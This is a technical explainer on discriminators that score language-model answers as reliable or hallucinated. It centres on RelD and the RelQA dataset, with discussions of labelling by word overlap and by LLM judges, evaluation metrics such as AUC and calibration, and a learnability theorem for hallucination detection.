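# Discriminators that classify language-model answers as reliable or hallucinated

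## What it means to classify an answer as hallucinated

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent answers that are false. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Hallucination detection is the task of finding such answers after a model has written them, and one method is to train a second model to do it.

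The model that writes the answer is the generator. The second model, the discriminator, takes the question and the answer and outputs a reliability score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be right. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, write the rule as

ĥ(y) = 1 if ŝ(y) < τ, and 0 otherwise,

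where y is the answer, ŝ(y) its score, τ the threshold, and 1 stands for a predicted hallucination. They keep a separate symbol, h(y), for whether the answer really contains a hallucination, which somebody has to establish by grading it. Evaluating a discriminator mostly means comparing ĥ with h.

*Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024 preprint; presented at CIKM in October 2023) describes a discriminator called RelD. It was designed to catch unreliable answers before anyone relied on them, especially in fields such as medicine and finance, where a factual error can lose money or endanger people. The researchers trained an existing language model, ELECTRA, on answers from five generators of the time, with labels that came largely from comparing each answer with a reference answer. RelD reads finished text and outputs a judgement. It doesn't change the generator or correct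 the answer, so a person or another program must act on any answer it flags.

One published example illustrates all the steps. Asked when freestyle skiing first became an Olympic sport, the generator answered that it joined the programme at the 1988 Winter Games. RelD took the question and this answer as input and produced a score. If the score was 0.2, for example, it fell below the threshold of 0.5 and gave the verdict "false", which is the published verdict. That verdict was correct, because the reference answer is 1992. RelD does not receive the reference answer as input. The reference answer is used for training and grading, and in ordinary use there is none.

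### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers call an answer hallucinated if it is false about the world or if it lacks support in a text that the model received with the question. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding standards world factuality and source faithfulness. Faithfulness is the older concern. Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source sentence, and those working on summarization then used it for statements that the document did not support. The use of the word for false claims about the world spread later, as people began asking models questions without giving them a source text.

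The two definitions can disagree about the same answer. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on summaries might well label this answer a hallucination, while one who works on open questions, without a source text, might not. If the model answered "221B Baker Street" instead, the labels would be reversed, at least for a grader who insists on real addresses. A discriminator's score for either answer could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

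Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit by specifying what counts as the reference world, which part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer is then hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Their scheme also allows a claim to be "unknown", which matters for statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Work on summaries has usually counted such statements as hallucinations even when they are true, but the unified definition does not.

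The common labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not help much, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Liu and colleagues report that work on summaries uses "extrinsic hallucination" for a statement that cannot be verified from the source, though it may be true. Kalai and colleagues apply the term to statements that contradict the training data or external reality. Rates of extrinsic hallucination from different papers may therefore measure different things.

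The RelD paper uses both senses. Its abstract refers to content that departs from the input source, while its introduction refers to factual errors and gives the example of a ChatGPT answer that treats Zhou Shuren and Lu Xun, two names for one writer, as two people. In practice, the labels depend mostly on how closely an answer resembles the dataset's reference answer, rather than on either definition, so a verdict of "hallucinated" from RelD is best read as "unlikely to match the reference".

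### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A model's "confidence" in an answer can mean several different quantities. The first is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer. The generator gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on everything before it, and the answer's probability is the product of these. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example.

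Wording causes a second distortion, which averaging over tokens does not remove. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer but split its probability between them. If a generator assigns 0.45 to one and 0.35 to the other, the answer has a total probability of 0.80, but neither string scores above 0.45. A right answer that can be phrased many ways can therefore look less likely than a wrong one with a single phrasing.

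String probability is still related to truth, and Kalai and colleagues make the relation precise. They turn a generator into a yes-or-no classifier by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They test it on a mixture, half valid statements and half errors drawn at random, and prove that

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

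Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If the dates never appeared in the training data, the classifier can't get its error rate much below one half, so the lower bound on the generator's error rate is close to 1. This result applies to classification using the generator's own probabilities. It leaves open whether a second model with other evidence, such as a passage containing the date, could do better.

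The second quantity is the generator's rating of its own answer. The generator receives the question again, together with the answer it wrote, and is asked to assess that answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of the method, uses the probability that the model then puts on the word "True", written P(True). Bouchard and Chauhan instead ask for "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure" and convert the replies to 1, 0 and 0.5. One can also ask for a percentage. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) rightly treats a probability printed in this way separately from the probabilities computed over tokens, because "70%" is itself generated text.

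A separate discriminator's rating is a third measure, because it comes from a different model. That model may be another general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, or one trained on graded answers, like RelD. In an invented example, the skiing answer, which is a long string, might have a probability of 0.05, while the generator rates its own answer at 0.9 and the discriminator rates it at 0.2. These figures would not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

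### Right and wrong verdicts

Comparing the discriminator's verdict with the answer's grade gives four possible outcomes, and Chen and colleagues give an example of each. Their discriminator, RelD, correctly classified "squint" as a reliable answer to a question about the common name for strabismus, and correctly classified a wrong date for freestyle skiing as hallucinated. It also classified a right answer as hallucinated when the question was which Apollo mission put Armstrong and Aldrin on the moon. Finally, it classified an answer about a phone company's customer care line as reliable although the answer was graded wrong. That grade is debatable, because the generator had offered three numbers, one of which was the reference answer.

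Now take 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 hallucinated, and suppose that a discriminator produces these verdicts (the counts are for illustration):

| Verdict | Answer is right | Answer is hallucinated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as hallucinated | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Passed as reliable | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, (28 + 50) / 100, or 78%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 28 / 38, or 74%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the discriminator catches, 28 / 40, or 70%. Raising the threshold flags more answers, so recall stays the same or rises, but false alarms usually increase too. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

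These definitions treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, the one to be detected. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, does the same. Bouchard and Chauhan predict hallucinations in their formula but label correct answers as 1 in their evaluations. With correct answers as the positive class, the same table gives a precision of 50 / 62, or 81%, and a recall of 50 / 60, or 83%. The discriminator is the same in both cases, so a precision figure is hard to interpret unless the paper says which class it refers to.

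Accuracy has a different weakness, which is that even a useless discriminator can score highly when hallucinations are rare. If the discriminator keeps the same error rates but judges 1,000 answers of which only 40 are hallucinated, it still catches 28 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the 960 right answers. Precision falls to 15% and accuracy rises to 83%, but flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 96%. In RelD's data, about 54% of the answers are labeled reliable, so flagging nothing would score only about 54%, and accuracy is more informative there.

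### Ranking and calibration

Unlike these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Swapping the positive class doesn't change the AUC if the direction of the score is also reversed.

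The three kinds of number differ in practice as well as in definition, as their AUCs on the same answers show. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.578 for an answer's log-probability on a set of science questions, using a small Qwen model, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Li and colleagues got better results from token probabilities. Averaged over their question-answering datasets, a score based on token probabilities reached 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.72 for the generator's own true-or-false rating. For Qwen3-8B the rating did better, with 0.77 against 0.67, so which of the two works better depends on the generator. A classifier trained on the generators' internal activations, rather than on text as RelD is, scored 0.81 for both models.

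Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put typical published AUCs for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They cite, for example, an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the same method scored 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, depending on the generator. A method's AUC depends on the test's generators, questions and grading rules, and can drop substantially when those change.

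AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Yona and colleagues show the difference with an extreme case in which 60% of the answers are right and every answer gets a score of 0.6. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another. Every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, and any threshold either passes every answer or flags every answer.

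A discriminator can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, its AUC is 1, but none of the answers scored 0.51 are right. This is easier to fix than a discriminator that gives every answer 0.6. With some graded answers, one can map 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0, but no remapping can separate answers that have the same score. Without that remapping, a fixed threshold of 0.5, which RelD uses, would pass every wrong answer.

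## Where the training labels come from

A discriminator like RelD learns from examples, each containing a question, an answer and a score for the answer's quality. People can score a few thousand answers by hand, but Chen and colleagues used 1.4 million, so they computed the scores, mostly by comparing each answer with a reference answer from an existing dataset. If that comparison has a consistent bias, such as scoring long answers too low, the discriminator learns that bias too.

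### Building RelQA

The training set, RelQA, combines nine public question-answering datasets, eight in English and one (DuReader) in Chinese. SQuAD's answers are short phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. MS MARCO contains questions that people typed into the Bing search engine, and each question in QuAC and CoQA continues a conversation. Together, the nine datasets supply 274,426 questions with reference answers.

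Chen and colleagues put every question to five generators: LLaMA (7 billion parameters), BLOOM (7 billion), GPT-J (6 billion), GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The prompt included the passage or earlier conversation that came with the question, so the task was closer to reading than to recalling facts. They split long texts into windows of 4,000 tokens and collected an answer for each window before selecting one. Each generator answered each question three times, and the majority answer went into the dataset. The dataset has 1,372,130 answers, five for each of 274,426 questions.

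The majority vote affects what a discriminator can learn. If a generator answered "1992" twice and "1988" once, RelQA contains only "1992". RelQA therefore keeps errors that a generator repeats, but one-off errors are probably rarer in it than in ordinary use, where people usually read a single answer.

RelQA's errors at least occurred naturally. A cheaper method is to ask a model to write false answers on purpose, but these are much easier to detect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), a separate group from RelD's, tested fine-tuned detectors on both kinds of error in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. The detectors reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had produced the hallucinations on request, but only 66% to 69% on datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations.

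### From many metrics to one label

Chen and colleagues score each answer with four families of metrics. For the family they call LLM-assessment metrics, a language model scores the answer's general goodness from 1 to 5 and rates its similarity to the reference answer.

Despite its name, the "human metric" is a rule that no human takes part in applying. An answer counts as reliable if it matches the reference and has a goodness of 4 or 5, and as unreliable if it differs from the reference and has a goodness of 1, 2 or 3. All other answers are ambiguous. Because most answers have high goodness ratings whether or not they match the reference, the rule leaves between 67% and 96% of answers ambiguous, depending on the dataset. Reliable answers are coded as 1, unreliable ones as 2 and ambiguous ones as 0, so a plain average would score unreliable answers highest. Chen and colleagues don't explain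 how they rescaled the codes.

The machine metrics are formulas, most of which compare the answer's text with the reference. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. BLEU is a similar measure from machine translation. BERTScore and three related metrics compare numerical representations of the words, so "film" and "movie" count as similar. Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 measure how little an answer repeats itself and ignore the reference, so even a wrong one-word answer gets the maximum Distinct-1 score.

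The composite metrics, finally, are the final score and the final tag. With every metric m on a scale from 0 to 1, the final score is in effect a weighted mean,

S = Σ wₖmₖ / Σ wₖ,

and the final tag is 1 (reliable) if S is above 0.5 and 0 (unreliable) otherwise. By this rule 743,910 answers are reliable and 628,220 are not.

The weights w went through two versions. At first Chen and colleagues chose them by judgment, giving word recall and the ROUGE scores more weight than the rest, for example double. Later they fitted the weights to ratings that volunteers had given to a sample of answers. Each metric's weight became

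w = 0.9 × AUC + 0.1 × r,

where AUC measures how well the metric agrees with the volunteers' right-or-wrong ratings, and r is its Pearson correlation with them (1 for a perfect linear relation, 0 for none). They settled on 0.9 and 0.1 because that split worked best.

The weights from this formula vary less than one might expect. A metric unrelated to human judgment has an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0, but it still gets a weight of 0.45. That is more than half the weight of a good metric with an AUC of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, which gets 0.77. Subtracting 0.5 from the AUC first would have given the unrelated metric a weight of 0.

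RelD's results improved after the fitting, against both the final tag and human ratings. The improvement against the tag is weak evidence, because the tags changed with the weights and may simply have become easier to predict. The improvement against human ratings is stronger evidence, but Chen and colleagues describe only one set of ratings, so they seem to have used the same ratings to adjust the labels and to evaluate the discriminator.

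The rule-based "human metric" and the final tag give very different pictures of the same answers:

| Dataset | Reliable by the rule | Unreliable by the rule | Ambiguous by the rule | Reliable by final tag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | 32.8% | 0.5% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| MS MARCO | 7.0% | 4.0% | 89.1% | 72.3% |
| DuReader | 0.4% | 8.3% | 91.3% | 58.6% |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 24.3% | 1.9% | 73.8% | 53.4% |
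| TriviaQA (web) | 25.8% | 1.8% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| HotpotQA | 19.8% | 2.7% | 77.5% | 47.8% |
| CoQA | 8.1% | 4.2% | 87.7% | 45.8% |
| NewsQA | 2.1% | 1.5% | 96.4% | 33.2% |
| QuAC | 0.8% | 17.2% | 82.0% | 16.4% |

In DuReader, for instance, fewer than one answer in 200 passes the rule, probably because two people, or a person and a model, rarely word a long answer identically. Under the final tag, 59% of the same answers pass.

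The last column also shows how much the label depends on the dataset. A discriminator could recognize QuAC questions, label every answer to them unreliable, and match 84% of their labels without assessing any answer. Always giving each dataset's more common label would match about 64% of labels if the datasets were weighted equally. This is a higher baseline for RelD than the 54% from labeling every answer reliable.

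Depending on the dataset, 43% to 68% of answers also have a final score near the cut-off, in the middle third of the scale (0.33 to 0.67). Answers scoring 0.49 and 0.51 have nearly the same measured quality but get opposite tags, and a modest change in the weights could swap the tags.

### When word overlap misleads

Several of RelD's metrics are based on counting shared words, as are the labels in much other work on hallucination detection. Suppose the reference answer is "Apollo 11 landed on the moon in 1969". The answer "Apollo 12 landed on the moon in 1969" is wrong, but seven of its eight words match. Its precision (the share of its words that occur in the reference) and recall are both 7/8, so its word F1 is 0.875. The answer "Apollo 11" may be fully correct, but its precision is 1 and its recall is only 2/8, so its F1 is 0.40.

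Combining several overlap metrics doesn't help, since they all make the same mistake. The table below computes each ROUGE score as an F1 and gives recall and ROUGE double weight in the mean:

| Metric | "Apollo 12 landed on the moon in 1969" (wrong) | "Apollo 11" (right) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word F1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Word recall | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.40 |
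| Weighted mean | 0.84 | 0.33 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the wrong answer is labeled "reliable" and the right one "unreliable". RelD's full set of metrics might still label the right answer reliable, because it includes the language model's ratings. Semantic similarity would help less, because most measures of it score sentences that differ in one number as very close. In QuAC, word overlap is in the lowest third of the scale for 88% of answers, while semantic similarity is in the highest third for 64%.

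Researchers who use a single overlap metric also disagree about the cut-off score. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) lists the labeling rules used in several well-known detector papers. One rule accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, while others require 0.5 or use a measure of sentence similarity. "Apollo 11", which scores 0.40, would be labeled correct under the first rule and hallucinated under a cut-off of 0.5. "Apollo 12 landed on the moon in 1969" would be labeled correct under both.

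The choice of labeling rule can change a detector's measured accuracy. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on two kinds of labels, one requiring an exact match with the reference answer and the other a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the same type of decision tree reached 73% accuracy with exact-match labels and 64% with ROUGE labels. They drew a separate balanced sample for each kind of label, so the two sets of answers weren't identical.

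A still simpler rule labels an answer factual if it contains the reference as a string. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses this rule and describes its faults. Short references can match inside unrelated words, as "Ali" would in "Australia". The search also covers text that the generator produced after it marked its answer as finished, so a match there is enough to label the response factual. An answer that contains the reference can also contain any number of false statements.

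### What people thought of the labels

To check how often overlap labels are wrong, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic labels with the consensus of three human annotators, who each graded 200 answers that the model Mistral-7B had given to NQ-Open questions. One label came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. The other came from an "LLM judge", a language model (here GPT-4o mini) that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct.

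| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The positive class here is "hallucinated", so a precision of 0.401 means the annotators accepted about six in ten of the answers that ROUGE flagged. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and low recall, but the table and the abstract both show the reverse. The figures are consistent with a sample containing 70 hallucinated answers, in which ROUGE flagged 167 answers and the judge flagged 91, each catching 67 of the 70.

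These counts also show that "agreement" is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. In plain percentages, ROUGE matched the humans on 48.5% of the answers, and the judge matched them on 86.5%.

The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it would on typical answers, because the researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Not all 200 cases can be disagreements, although the researchers describe the sample that way in one place. ROUGE and the judge each correctly labeled 96% of the hallucinations, so they must have agreed on most of those. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, though they agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.799).

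The gap between the two labels is still large outside this sample. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions with no example answers in the prompt, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. Most of ROUGE's mistakes come from length. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so only one word matched and the F1 was 0.15, well under the 0.3 cut-off. With a one-word reference, no answer of six words or more can reach 0.3, even if it is correct. ROUGE also passes some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes".

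ROUGE labels favor any detector that responds to answer length. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, counting the tokens in an answer gave an AUC of 0.934 against ROUGE labels, higher than any of the six detectors in the study, but only 0.634 against the judge's labels. The detectors' AUCs fell too. The largest drop was for perplexity, a score based on the generator's token probabilities, which went from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that divides by the lower number, and the fall from the starting value is 31%. The top detector also changed, from a method based on the generator's internal activations under ROUGE labels to semantic entropy under the judge's.

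The choice of labels made less difference with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. When the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's, the detection score averaged over three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. Overlap labels are therefore riskiest when a generator writes long answers to questions with short references. Including several example answers in the prompt, which encourages shorter answers, reduced the problem for both models.

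ROUGE is still useful as a continuous score. Ranking answers by their ROUGE scores, instead of cutting at 0.3, gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 against the judge's labels, better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other metrics. Much of the labeling error therefore comes from the cut-off. This favors RelD's approach, which starts with a continuous score and cuts it later, although its cut-off of 0.5 is no better justified than 0.3.

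### Mixing metrics doesn't guarantee a good label

Chen and colleagues hoped that a mixture of metrics would balance out the faults of each. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tried a different mixture and got a poor result. His composite score multiplies three parts:

(1 − factual error rate)^0.4 × (coherence)^0.3 × (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3.

The factual error rate is the share of an answer's claims that contradict known facts, and the fabrication rate is the share that no source supports. Coherence measures how similar the answer's sentences are to each other. The score multiplies these parts, so an answer whose claims are all false scores zero however coherent it is. RelD uses a weighted mean instead, so fluent, varied wording can offset a wrong fact.

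Cherif collected 600 answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each, and held back 180 of them to test the score. The score's correlation with answer quality was 0.103, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality. Before he reversed some component scores that had come out backwards, the correlation was −0.208. Even the small positive figure is doubtful. He reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a correlation of that size on 180 answers gives a p-value of about 0.17.

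"Quality" in this test meant an automatic match with the reference answer, not a human rating, so the result partly reflects matching errors. It is also not direct evidence against RelD's final score, because Cherif set his weights by hand and used much weaker generators. But it does show that a formula with plausible components can carry almost no information about whether an answer is right, so researchers need to check such a formula against independent grades before training on it.

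### Labels from an LLM judge

Many researchers now label answers with an LLM judge instead of word overlap. *CHORD* (2026) rejects ROUGE labels because right answers in different words score low and fluent wrong ones can score high. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trains its detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini. It checked this judge on 1,853 human-labeled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of the answers and missed fewer than 1% of the errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o mini's agreement was much lower, at 86.5%, but that earlier sample contained more hard cases.

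However, a more capable judge doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues show that the two senses of the word, unsupported and false, also lead to different labels for short reference answers whenever a correct answer adds a true detail. If the reference is "Apollo 11" and the answer is "Apollo 11, commanded by Neil Armstrong", a judge that checks for support in the reference labels the answer hallucinated, while one that checks whether it is true accepts it.

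The researchers had 900 answers labeled by hand for factual correctness and compared these labels with automatic ones, including those from seven LLM judges. For most combinations of judge and generator, the judge's labels agreed better with the human labels, with fewer false alarms, when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct rather than whether the reference supported it. Strong judges showed this effect too. Prompt wording affected two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to different degrees, so capability alone doesn't determine the size of this bias.

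Papers also disagree on how to label refusals. *CHORD* puts "I don't know" in the same class as a correct answer, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is different from asserting something false. *The Illusion of Progress* counts it as a hallucination, and so does *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* unless the reply contains the reference. The choice of label would determine whether a discriminator learns to pass or flag refusals.

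### Why a detector needs examples of errors

All of these methods label wrong answers as well as right ones. Correct text is plentiful and labeled errors are expensive, but in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified setting, training on correct text alone usually can't work.

In their model, each possible "world" is a set of true statements, and the detector is given the list of possible worlds but not told which one is real. Call the real one K, and let G be the set of statements the generator can produce. The generator hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. An adversary presents the true statements to the detector one at a time, in any order, but must eventually present every one. At each step the detector may also check whether particular statements are in G, and it then guesses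 whether the generator hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

A detector that sees only true statements can't tell a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet. For example, let the statements be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only statements 1 to n are true, and in one further world all of them are. The generator produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every numbered world but not in the world where all statements are true. An adversary keeps showing the detector statement 1 until it guesses "hallucinates", as it eventually must, because world 1 might be the real one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector guesses "hallucinates" again, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all are true and the generator never hallucinates, but the detector guesses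 wrong infinitely often.

The general theorem is that a detector can succeed for a given list of worlds if and only if some learner can identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. Learning theorists call the learner's task language identification in the limit. E. Mark Gold introduced it in 1967. It is rarely possible, and Dana Angluin worked out the exact conditions in 1980.

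The proof shows how to use a solution to either task to solve the other. A learner that has identified K can check more and more statements and report a hallucination as soon as it finds one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify K. It first discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has seen. Some wrong candidates remain because they contain all of K and more, so the learner runs the detector on each one left as if it were a generator. The detector eventually reports a hallucination for any candidate with statements outside K. The learner rules those candidates out and picks the first one that remains on the list.

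The paper's example is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. The paper states that no detector can succeed when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. But a detector can succeed here, because the smallest multiple of a number is the number itself. Once that number has appeared, the smallest number seen so far identifies the world.

With labeled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds. Suppose the adversary must present every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector then only has to check whether the generator can produce any statement labeled false. If the generator hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will be right from then on. If the generator doesn't hallucinate, the detector never raises a false alarm.

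Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on expert feedback, and in a general way it is, but their model is much simpler than practice. It has no questions or prompts, every statement is plainly true or false, and the detector has unlimited computing power and time. The detector also judges the generator as a whole, while RelD has to judge single answers. The researchers argue that these simplifications strengthen their negative result, since a task that is impossible under easy conditions should be no easier in practice. However, the same simplifications make the positive result less applicable to practice. The successful detector only looks statements up, and it needs every false statement to eventually appear with a label. A trained discriminator has to judge answers that nobody has labeled, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

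The theorem also assumes that all labels are correct, and Karbasi and colleagues do not settle what happens when some are wrong. RelQA tags 628,220 answers as unreliable, but an unknown share of them are correct answers with unusual wording. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that label errors significantly hindered detection when they depended on the content of the example rather than occurring at random. Labeling by overlap produces such errors because it mislabels long answers and paraphrases far more often than others. The same team's data collection shows that low overlap can be a weak sign of error. To find likely hallucinations, they selected questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, then had people check three models' answers to those questions against the source passages. Only about 35% of the answers contained a hallucination.

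## Predicting ten classes instead of a score

RelD's training labels start out as final scores between 0 and 1, so Chen and colleagues first tried regression, training the network to output a single number close to the score. This worked poorly, so they divided the scores into ten classes and trained the network to predict the class. The method is much like training a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal, except that the score classes have an order.

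### The network and its 128-token input

RelD uses ELECTRA, an encoder language model, which turns text into numerical representations instead of continuing it. RelD takes the question, its context and the generator's answer together as input, and a final layer converts ELECTRA's representation of them into class probabilities.

Chen and colleagues trained the discriminator in batches of 32 examples for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00002. Most of their tests use ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and, for each part, tests a network trained on the other nine. If each network was trained on nine tenths of RelQA, its training took about 39,000 updates per epoch and 770,000 in all.

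Twenty epochs is far more than the two to four that BERT's developers recommended for this kind of training, and every extra pass makes the network more likely to memorize examples. This is a particular worry with RelQA because it holds five answers to every question. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept each question's answers together when they split the data. If they didn't, many test questions also appeared in RelD's training data, with other generators' answers and their labels, and the test results would overstate how well RelD does on new questions.

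RelD's input length is a bigger limitation. The question, context and answer together must fit in 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. The generators had windows of up to 4,000 tokens, about 30 times as long. If a question takes 15 tokens and the answer 20, about 90 remain for the context, enough for three or four sentences. ELECTRA accepts 512 tokens, so the shorter limit was a choice, presumably to save memory and time.

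Suppose a NewsQA question concerns a detail in the tenth paragraph of a news article. The generator had that paragraph, but RelD probably gets only the opening of the article. RelD can still detect that the answer is a place when the question asked for a date. It can also use facts that ELECTRA learned in pretraining and what it learned about the kinds of answer that usually score well in NewsQA. But with contexts this long, it can't test whether the source supports the answer, and a lack of support is one of the two things its developers meant by hallucination.

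Chen and colleagues don't explain which part of a long input they cut or report any test with longer inputs, so we don't know how much the limit hurts performance. RelD's accuracy of about 85% against the final tag suggests that the question and answer alone are often enough to predict the label. That fits the earlier finding that recognizing the dataset would be enough to match about 64% of labels.

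They did compare ELECTRA with three other encoders. The table gives averages over the five generators:

| Encoder | Accuracy against the final tag | AUC against human ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| RoBERTa | 0.841 | 0.837 |
| DeBERTa | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| ELECTRA | 0.854 | 0.851 |

The ranking is the same for every generator and on both measures, so ELECTRA's lead over BERT is probably real. Its lead over DeBERTa is about half a percentage point of accuracy, and most of the difference in AUC comes from one generator, BLOOM. Chen and colleagues report no margins of error for the comparison.

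ELECTRA's original training resembles RelD's task. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA was trained to mark the words in a text that a small generator had replaced with plausible alternatives. That training might well make a network more likely to detect "1988" where "1992" belongs. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, however, because the four encoders also differ in other ways.

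### Two ways to learn a score

With regression, the network outputs a single number ŝ for each answer, and training reduces the squared error

L = (ŝ − S)²,

where S is the final score. If several answers look alike to the network but have different scores, the output that minimizes this loss is their average.

For classification, Chen and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into k intervals of equal width. A score S then belongs to class

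c = ⌊kS⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and a score of exactly 1 goes into the last class. With ten classes, 0.81 and 0.89 are both in class 9, while 0.79 is in class 8. The network produces one output zᵢ per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Training reduces the cross-entropy

L = −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. All terms but one disappear, which leaves L = −log p_c. The loss therefore depends only on the probability that the network gives to the right class.

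The evidence for switching from regression to classification is weak. Chen and colleagues write that regression "performs poorly, possibly" because of the squared error, but they report no regression results, so a reader can't tell how poorly it did or by which measure. The switch also changed both the form of the output and the loss. To separate their effects, one could train a network with ten softmax outputs on the squared error of the mean score they predict, or keep the single output and use the absolute error. An unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the poor regression performance.

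They also suggest that classes may help the network capture subtle differences between scores. If anything, sorting scores into classes removes such differences, since 0.81 and 0.89 get the same label.

### Cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes

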